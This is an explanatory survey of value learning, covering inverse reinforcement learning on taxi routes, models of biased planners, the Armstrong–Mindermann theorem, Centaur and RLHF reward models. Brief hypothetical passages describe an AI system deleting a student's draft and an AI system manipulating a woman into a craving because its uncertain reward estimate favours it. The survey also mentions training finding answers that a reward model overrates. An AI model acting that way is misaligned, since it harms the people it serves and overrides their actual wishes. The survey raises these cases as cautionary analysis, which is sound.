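Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours of driving during a twelve-week period. The researchers matched the records to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips at points where a cab stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30 percent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing.

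The researchers described each route with 22 features: the miles on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and how often the driver went straight on or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. They assumed that the weights on these features were the same for every destination and fitted one set for all 25 drivers. To save time, they compared each observed route only with other reasonably good ones, so they had to decide which routes the drivers were choosing between.

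For the test, they gave each model the start and end of a trip and had it predict the route:

| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips at least 90 percent matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Lowest-cost route using that model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

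Maximum-margin planning fits weights to make the observed routes score clearly better than any alternative, which works badly when drivers are inconsistent. The maximum-entropy model performed better than all the others, by a statistically significant amount. It also gave the routes drivers took a higher probability than the junction-by-junction model did, with an average log probability of −6.85 against −7.91. If these are natural logarithms, the maximum-entropy model gave the route on a typical trip nearly three times the probability.

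These are good predictions, though the fastest route alone already covers 72 percent of the distance. Some of the improvement may not reflect what drivers want. The baseline estimates travel time from each road's listed speed. If traffic lights make local streets slower than that, a driver who cares only about time will avoid them, and the model will record a dislike of local streets. A taxi driver may also take a road because the passenger asks for it.

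Predicting a driver's route doesn't require knowing why drivers avoid a street. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the model can also guess where a driver is going from the first part of the trip, so a system could warn of a traffic jam ahead without asking for the destination. But they want to use the weights to recommend routes too, and for that the reason matters. If drivers avoid a street because it is slow at five o'clock, rather than because they dislike it, a recommendation to avoid it will be wrong at midnight.

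### The tempted diner

The taxi model treats departures from the best route as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers systematic departures. In its examples, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and goes in. Another branch of the store was closer to where she started, so she would have done better to go there if she had wanted a donut all along. Beth starts from the same place and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids passing the store.

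Evans and colleagues explain both walks by hyperbolic discounting. The utility of an outcome d steps away is divided by 1 + k·d, where k sets how impatient the person is. When k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both sums are delayed by thirty days, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but once the thirty days have passed, the person prefers the $100.

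The diner works in the same way. Suppose a donut brings 10 units of pleasure on arrival and 6 units of discomfort one step later, for a total of 4. Lunch at the cafe brings 5 on arrival and 9 one step later, for a total of 14. (These utilities and the distances below are illustrative.) With k at 1, the options look like this:

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second store |
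|---|---|---|---|
| Donut at the nearer store | 3 | 1.3 | – |
| Donut at the store on the way | 4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Cafe by the short path | 6 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Cafe by the detour | 8 | 1.5 | – |

At the start, taking the short path to the cafe looks best. But at the door of the store, the pleasure of the donut is immediate and the cafe is still two steps away, so the donut is worth more, 7.0 to 3.9.

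Alice and Beth have the same utilities but plan differently. Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a naive planner. She assumes that she will keep weighing the options as she does at the start, so she takes the short path and ends up with the donut. Beth is a sophisticated planner, who knows that her weighing will change. She foresees that the short path would lead her to the donut, worth only 1.0, so she compares the nearer store at 1.3 with the detour at 1.5 and takes the detour.

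Evans and colleagues infer preferences from such walks by considering many possible diners. The diners differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their impatience, how randomly they choose, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of hyperbolic discounting. For each diner, they calculate how likely she would be to take the observed path, multiply by how plausible she was beforehand, and rescale so that the results add up to one. This applies Bayes' theorem to all of a diner's traits together, not just her utilities. For Alice's path, it leaves mainly two explanations: she chooses almost at random, or she is naive and likes the cafe more than the donut store, but not by enough to resist the donut store.

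Evans and colleagues then give their model three walks by the same diner. She eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, when she takes Beth's detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that she prefers the cafe. The detour is the main reason, since people don't usually walk further to avoid something unless they expect to be tempted by it. Likewise, if the man who stays up with his video game had lent his controller to a neighbour on one of the thirty evenings, that would be better evidence that he wants to sleep than his late nights are that he doesn't.

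Still, 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on what the researchers assumed beforehand. The probability rises if they assume very noisy diners are less likely, and presumably falls if they assume such diners are more likely.

### People judging the diner

Evans and colleagues had no true utilities to compare their estimates with, so they asked people to judge the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They had already seen her go to the vegetarian cafe twice and knew that she had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

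The second experiment did not specify what the diner liked or knew. For Beth's walk, it also closed a noodle shop along the way. Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Many suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer donut store or liked the further one better, or that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and settled for the cafe when she found it closed. They mentioned temptation less often than mistaken beliefs or plain preferences, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. So temptation is the natural explanation only when we already know that the diner likes the cafe and knows the area.

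In the third experiment, fifty people saw the three walks, in which she chose donuts twice and lunch at the cafe once. Evans and colleagues report that 54 percent thought she preferred the cafe, and they describe this as a majority that agrees with the model. But their margin is 7 points either way, so the result is also compatible with an even split. The result does show that people don't simply count visits, because then nearly everyone would have said she preferred donuts.

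Human judges are a reasonable check on whether an inference makes sense, but they may make the same mistake as the model. Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard. No judge tested the model's assumption that the diner's preference is her utilities before discounting, which makes giving in at the door an error by definition. Infante and colleagues made the same objection to correcting people's answers with prospect theory. Someone who thinks a pleasure matters more when it is close could accept every number in the table and still say that Alice made the right choice.

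### Learning the biases from data

Anyone who models a person's bias has to pick the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. If we assume hyperbolic discounting instead, we may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an AI system acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

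Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person plans. Behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's biases from their goals, so the researchers assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

They tested this on simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of simulated person. Six chose the best action by their own lights: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations. A neural network learned to imitate the planner, and the researchers then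 searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. As a score, they worked out the best way to act on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward this would earn:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
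| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an untrained network | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but a neural network imitates a planner imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1 percent of the maximum, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The results in their appendix suggest a milder conclusion. The exact planner's assumption is correct when the person is optimal, but across all twelve kinds of simulated person it averaged only 71.9 percent, well below the networks that learned the bias.

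The last row of the table is the most instructive, because the method that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing useful about the rewards. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted actions after they moved the walls of the maze. For the optimal planner, the method that started from an untrained network was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. The untrained network had no starting assumption to constrain it, so the method could arrive at any combination of planner and rewards that fit.

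Shah and colleagues simulated all of these people and programmed their biases, because checking the inferred rewards required knowing the true ones. Real people probably plan differently in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that makes the learning possible.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm

The exact planner in this experiment assumes nearly optimal behaviour, so its results for the other simulated people show what happens when that assumption is wrong. It still earned 96 to 97 percent of the maximum for the naive and the sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, so ignoring their systematic bias did almost no harm. But ignoring random noise ruined the estimate, and the exact planner earned only 8.7 percent for the noisy version of the optimal planner.

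This result differs from the diner example because the diner's bias changes where she ends up, so an observer who ignores it gets her preference backwards. The discounters in the mazes usually reached the best square eventually. Shah and colleagues suggest that when a simulated person does so, an observer who assumes optimality can work out which square is best, and going there and staying is close to the best anyone can do. The failure with noisy people looks like an extreme case of the harm that Ghosal and colleagues found in overestimating someone's reliability.

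In the example of the man with three routes, errors of similar size can have very different effects. If he chooses twice as consistently as we assume, both of our estimated weights will be twice as large as they should be. Their ratio stays the same, so we would still estimate that he'd travel up to 37 seconds longer to avoid a left turn, and we would recommend the same route. Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless in this example, as long as the level we assume isn't zero.

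Suppose we have the noise right but are slightly wrong about what he believes. He thinks the avenue takes 11 minutes, when it really takes 12, so he prefers it to the back streets partly because he expects to save a minute. Then 2θ₂ is −(ln 3 − 0.90), or about −0.20, and he dislikes a left turn only as much as 7 extra seconds of driving. If he believes the avenue takes 10.5 minutes, θ₂ becomes positive, and his choices imply that he likes left turns. An error of a minute and a half about a 12-minute drive is easy to make. Observing more trips would not reveal it, because the fitted probabilities match his choices exactly whichever belief we assume, but asking him how long he thinks the avenue takes would.

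### Routes in a simulated Shanghai

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) replaces road features with the values of sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers measure these by fuel use, a comfort cost that is higher on faster roads, and travel time. They simulate drivers on a map of 714 road segments from Shanghai, and each driver weighs the three values. The method first uses comparisons between routes to learn what each value means, and then uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find how much weight each driver gives the values.

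The learned weights reproduced the simulated drivers' routes perfectly, apart from ties between equally good ones. Some of the weights were still wrong:

| Driver's true weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 |

The first driver doesn't care about fuel at all, but the method gives sustainability a weight of 0.15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together from road to road, so more weight on one makes up for less on the other. As long as this pattern holds, the error does no harm. If the driver switched to a car that uses little fuel in slow traffic, the true and learned weights could lead to different routes.

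The same method recovered the weights almost perfectly in a simulated fire, where a firefighter weighs professional practice against saving as many people as possible. Apart from the difference in correlation, it may have helped that the simulated firefighters chose with some randomness, while the drivers always took their best route. Someone who sometimes takes the second-best option shows how close it was to the best, as well as which one they prefer. In both cases the simulated people did maximise a weighted sum of the values, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave the question of how well this describes real people to future work.

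### Preferences and errors estimated together in language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and decision errors at the same time, as Evans and colleagues did for the diner. Three language models play games for tokens with a scripted partner whose strategy they know. In one game, contributing tokens gives the partner more than the contributor gives up. Utility depends on the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and an effect on the environment.

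Someone who contributes little may care little about the partner, or may fail to think ahead to later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore fit five more numbers that describe how the player decides: how closely choices follow utility, how much weight later rounds get, how often the player looks only one round ahead, how strongly the player tends to repeat the previous action, and how often the player picks at random. They report that this model predicts new choices better than one that assumes optimal planning, and that estimates from one game help predict choices in the others.

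Language models have an advantage as subjects because researchers can tell them what to value and then check whether the estimate agrees. Abels and colleagues wrote instructions for 23 different sets of priorities. Across the three games, the correlation between the intended and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92. This is encouraging, though the result depends on both how well the method works and how well the language model follows its instructions.

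Language models instructed to care only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.88 in one game and 0.99 in another, but only 0.42 in the third, where players draw on a shared resource that can run out. It is hard to tell why the third estimate was so low. Perhaps the models followed their instructions less closely in that game. But drawing less from the resource can both protect it and raise the player's own earnings, so concern for the environment and self-interest may lead to the same choice, as saving fuel and saving time do on Shanghai's roads.

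## Why predicting behaviour perfectly would not reveal a utility function

The methods so far work from a limited number of choices, but more data on behaviour would not be enough to correct all their mistakes. In a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer could not work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, including those that will never arise.

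### The theorem and its proof

The observer knows the policy π and is looking for the planner p and reward function R that produced it. Any pair with p(R) = π fits everything the person does. The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function we give it. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it means that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

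This problem is worse than the ambiguity about the woman on the highway. If we know that she always takes the best route, we can narrow down her preferences by watching her on other road maps. If we don't know how she chooses routes, other maps don't help, because the policy already includes what she would do on them. Bayes' theorem doesn't help either, because to calculate how likely a policy is under a reward function, we have to average over planners, which requires deciding beforehand how probable each planner is.

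The policy doesn't imply that a planner uses its input, so the observer has to assume it. The assumption is sensible for people, since a planner that ignores its input arguably isn't planning.

### Five explanations of a lost game

Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where a knight can take it, and loses the game. Most people would say that she wanted to win and overlooked the knight. At least four other explanations fit her play equally well:

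| What she wants | How she chooses | The queen move |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks for moves that help her win, but overlooks some replies | A mistake |
| Nothing | Plays the same moves whatever she wants | Neither good nor bad |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | Exactly right |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | A mistake, like all her other moves |
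| To lose | Looks for moves that help her win, but overlooks some replies | A lucky success |

The player who wants nothing has a reward of zero everywhere and the planner from the proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indifferent.

The player who wants to make exactly the moves she makes has the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to her policy's move in each position and 0 to every other move. Her planner is greedy, meaning it picks the move with the highest immediate reward. That is always her policy's move, so she plays perfectly by her own standards.

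If we reverse both parts, the reward becomes −R_π and the planner minimises reward instead of maximising it. The two reversals cancel out, so she makes the same moves. She now loses a point on every move, when any other legal move would have lost her none. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate, and each does little more than restate the policy.

We get the player who wants to lose by reversing the sensible explanation in the same way. We assume that her goal is to lose and that she pursues the opposite of her goal, so her good moves count as errors.

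Offering her $1,000 to lose would not reveal what she wants, because her response to the offer is also part of her policy, and each explanation already accounts for it. If she ignores the money and plays as before, the last explanation still fits if she is also bad at getting money.

### Why simpler explanations are no better

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

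Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the chess player is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, and we can build the degenerate pairs from the policy with very little extra code. The indifferent planner needs an instruction to ignore its input, and its reward function is 0. The greedy planner needs a loop that finds the highest-scoring move, and its reward function needs a line that gives 1 to the move in the policy. If these additions take at most 300 bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,300 bits. Even a sensible explanation of her play can therefore be at most 300 bits shorter than either degenerate pair.

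Reversing both parts of the sensible pair adds even less complexity. A program that looks for the lowest score needn't be any longer than one that looks for the highest, and "1 for a loss" is as short as "1 for a win". We therefore can't use Occam's razor to determine whether she wants to win or lose.

These results depend on the programming language. We could invent one in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes billions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the constructions above add only a few bits, and they prove their results for such languages. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, but this condition is easy to accept because ordinary programming languages have the loops and minus signs that the constructions use.

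So far we know only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, so the sensible pair could still be somewhat shorter. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a sensible pair that was 300 bits shorter than the degenerate ones would be far more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They don't prove this, and they point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the whole problem.

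They give three reasons for the conjecture:

- A sensible pair has to specify how large every bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The pair would have to capture why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about Allais's gambles after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging, which isn't in the policy.
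- Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences, and haven't found one.

The first reason is incomplete, because a sensible pair can be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, which is extremely complex too. If the player's brain contains something like a wish to win and something like a search for good moves, perhaps the shortest program for her play contains them as well. The second reason is better, because it concerns information that the sensible pair has and the policy lacks. But it works only if there is no short way to calculate her mistakes from her policy, and the main evidence for that is that nobody has found one.

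If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor could rule out the degenerate pairs. It still couldn't rule out the explanation that the player wants to lose, because that explanation is as short as the sensible one.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. We could count running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but we could still divide the complexity between them by calling the player indifferent when she has the white pieces and greedy when she has the black ones.

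### What a wrong guess could cost

An AI system that can't identify someone's reward function might still look for a policy that does tolerably well under every possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that this can achieve little. A policy's regret is how much less value it gets than the best policy, as measured by a given reward function. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

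We can see why by taking the reward function for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, say by 100 points. Suppose the system's policy earns 70 points more than the worst one, so its regret is 30. If the person's true reward function is the negative of this one, the worst policy becomes the best and the system's regret is 70. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. This is a bound on the worst case, not an estimate of how likely that case is.

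The ambiguity gets more dangerous when the system can change how people behave. A policy covers everything a person does, including what she does after someone manipulates her. Suppose a system is 99 percent sure that manipulation would only make a woman act against her wishes, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she truly wants whatever she pursues afterwards. Leaving her alone is worth 10 points either way. Making her crave something easy to get is worth 200 points if the craving counts as what she wants, and 9 if her original wishes count instead. Manipulating her therefore has an expected value of 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9, or about 10.9 points, which is more than 10, so the system does it. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument is in an appendix to the paper. The system also chooses the craving, so it can search for one that gives manipulation the higher expected value.

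### Centaur, a general model of human choices

Nobody has a complete record of anyone's policy, but researchers have built models that predict choices across many kinds of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the best known of these, Centaur, which they made by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on the results of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and planning. They wrote out each participant's session as text and trained the model to predict only the participant's responses.

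They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On these participants' choices, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 percent for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialised models, which include a version of prospect theory, in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some new settings, such as a familiar planning task with magic carpets in place of spaceships.

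Some critics suspect that Centaur takes shortcuts. Two studies, each covering four experiments, reported that it keeps most of its accuracy when the prompt contains only the person's earlier choices or leaves out the instructions. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested for shortcuts in fourteen smaller successors to Centaur, which they trained on the same data. When they hid the feedback and what participants had seen, but kept the format and the earlier choices, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. This is good evidence that these models use the content of the task.

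In the same study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur on Psych-101. All the models performed about equally well there, possibly because they were near the limit of what anyone could predict. But on eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary language model that had no training on human choices. These models therefore fall short of the theorem's observer, who knows what a person would do in every situation.

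*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that produces the behaviour. A theory of memory should rule out the possibility that people remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the true pattern. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about treating a match in behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms.

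### What Centaur's predictions leave open

Even perfect predictions of behaviour would not determine people's preferences, for the reason the theorem gives. In one of Centaur's tests, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and they sometimes pick the one they know less about. Psychologists describe this with an information bonus, the number of points that people in effect add to the less familiar machine. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explores in this way about as much as people do.

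Suppose a woman is choosing between two machines. The more familiar one has averaged 50 points and the less familiar one 45, and her information bonus for the less familiar machine is 8. On her last turn she picks the less familiar machine, because 45 + 8 is more than 50. If the bonus belongs in her reward function, she enjoys finding things out, and she gave up 5 points for something worth 8 to her. If it belongs in her planner, she was following a rule of thumb that helps early in the game but is pointless on the last turn, so she wasted 5 points. The predictions are the same in both cases, but an assistant playing for her should pick the less familiar machine in the first case and the more familiar one in the second.

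A readable mechanism of the kind Orr and colleagues want wouldn't necessarily reveal a utility function. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to develop one for an experiment in which people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The resulting formula fits the choices as well as Centaur does. It combines counting the good ratings with following the most reliable expert, which explains why people sometimes choose the product with fewer good ratings. But we can't tell from the formula whether they are wrong to do so unless we know whether they want the better product or a quick decision.

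### Assumptions that people share

In everyday life, people seem to infer what others want from their behaviour without difficulty. Anyone watching the chess game would say that the player overlooked the knight, not that she wanted to lose it. But the theorem applies to human observers as well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and can't have been learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a preference and as roughly rational behaviour.

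*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey of ways around the theorem, suggests that people have built-in expectations about how behaviour relates to preferences. One commenter's explanation is that we understand other people by simulating them on a similar brain, which is why we find it harder to guess the goals of someone whose brain works unusually. If so, an AI system won't necessarily have the same expectations, and someone will have to supply them.

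A few assumptions might be enough. Suppose the player groans as soon as she lets go of the queen, and we assume that people groan at moves that don't serve their goals. With this one assumption, the groan rules out all four strange explanations. A player who wants nothing, or who wants exactly the moves she makes, has no reason to groan. One who wants to avoid all her moves should groan at every move, and one who wants to lose should be pleased with this one.

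The groan does this only because of the assumption. Without the assumption, the groan is one more piece of behaviour, which the indifferent planner produces along with the rest of her behaviour. The same is true of her saying "I wanted to win". Even with the assumption, the groan doesn't show exactly what she wanted, since she might have groaned because she wanted to protect her rating or to impress her opponent.

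Some experimental evidence supports the hope that weak assumptions can help a lot. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the loose assumption that people plan almost optimally turned useless estimates of the rewards into good ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of that work a promising first try. But the simulated people had only one bias at a time, and their goals were squares in a maze. Observers also agree about the chess player partly because the rules of chess define winning, and they would agree much less about Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

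### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour, so it does not cover evidence about how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

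She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both versions take the same action, but the code would show which one she is.

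This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the signals in a brain have no labels. Research on Centaur shows how far we are from knowing what those signals represent. Binz and colleagues recorded Centaur's internal activity during a planning task and used it to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the same task. It predicted them better than Llama's activity did, but that correlation doesn't tell us which signal, if any, represents what the person wants.

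Even if every signal were labelled, we would need a normative assumption about which signals count as preferences. Armstrong later chose to start from the comparisons people make in their own mental models, which he calls partial preferences.

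## Reward models trained on people's comparisons of outputs

Companies that train language models estimate human preferences on a far larger scale than any experiment described so far. They ask people to choose between pairs of answers, and they get around the theorem by assuming a simple planner, in which people pick the better answer with some noise. They then train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the companies train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe it as the dominant way of aligning language models with human preferences.

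### Fitting the scores

A rater sees two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks A. The reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between them into a predicted probability of the rater's choice. The loss for this comparison is

−ln P(A over B) = ln(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The loss is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the choice the person made. Training changes the network to minimize the total loss over all the comparisons, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the model.

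A real reward model has an enormous number of adjustable weights, but two are enough to show how the fit works. Suppose the score of an answer is

r = w₁·errors + w₂·length,

where we count factual errors and measure length in hundreds of words. Both weights start at 0, so the model gives every choice a probability of 50 percent. The first rater prefers a correct answer of 100 words to a 300-word answer with one error. Each training step adds this to the weights:

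step size × (1 − P) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer).

Here P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a step size of 0.4, the change is 0.4 × 0.5 × (−1, −2) = (−0.2, −0.4). The chosen answer now scores 1 point more than the rejected one. Its predicted probability rises to 73 percent, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

The model now penalises a hundred extra words twice as much as an error, which is probably not what the rater meant. The two answers differed by two hundred words and one error, and we can't tell from one choice which difference mattered. The next rater prefers a correct 300-word answer to a 100-word answer with one error. The model had given this choice a probability of only 35 percent, so the correction is larger. The weights become −0.46 per error and +0.12 per hundred words, and the model now favours the answer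 the rater chose in both comparisons.

If raters chose the correct answer every time, training could always reduce the loss by increasing the reward model's penalty for errors. The model's weights settle at a finite size only if raters are sometimes inconsistent or the developer penalises large weights.

In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

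average score − λ × divergence from the original model.

The divergence measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model's probabilities to the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent in their analysis.

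### Backflips from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of this method. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in small problems, and this paper made the method work for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, rated them equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. Meanwhile, the program kept practising against the latest estimate of the reward, and this practice produced new clips to compare.

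On eight robot tasks, the program trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of the raters' time. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand.

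"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Under the plain model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in scores grows, but people occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. If two clips differ by 10 points and the rater picks the worse one, the loss is 10 under the plain model but only 3 with the change, so a careless click distorts the scores less.

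Language models are now the most important use of the method. Raters usually compare complete answers, and the developer fits one reward model to everyone's choices. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena uses the same fitting method to rank language models, scoring each model instead of each answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most training still treats an answer as a single step and that, as far as they know, comparisons of whole conversations are not yet widely used.

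### What raters are reporting

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For a four-legged robot, they asked for clips of the robot standing upright. The contractors had no particular stake in how a simulated robot moves, so their answers measure how well a clip matched the instructions.

Raters of language models are in a similar position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that raters have a lot of freedom to interpret instructions to prefer helpful, harmless and honest answers, and that their interpretations differ. They also cite experiments in which people changed their choices because they knew they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A reward model predicts what people choose as raters, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

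Even if raters say exactly what they think, fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how their values lead to their choices. A result from the racing game Enduro, one of the games Christiano and colleagues used, suggests that the usual assumption was wrong there. Human feedback worked better than the game's own score. Raters gave the program credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, while the score increased only when it passed them.

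### Reward collected or distance from the best course

The usual assumption is that people compare clips by the total reward collected in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best course of action. They call this departure regret. In a game without chance events, the regret of a clip is

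best total from the start − (reward collected + best total from where the clip ends).

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Every move costs $1, the delivery pays $50, and landing on a coin pays $1. In one clip the van makes three moves towards the destination. In the other it makes three moves in the opposite direction and lands on a coin.

| | Towards the destination | Away, to the coin |
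|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −3 | −2 |
| Best reward still possible | 48 | 42 |
| Total | 45 | 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

If people judge by the reward collected, they should have a 73 percent chance of choosing the trip to the coin when the noise is 1. If they judge by regret, they should have a 99 percent chance of choosing the van that is making progress on its delivery, which most of us would also choose.

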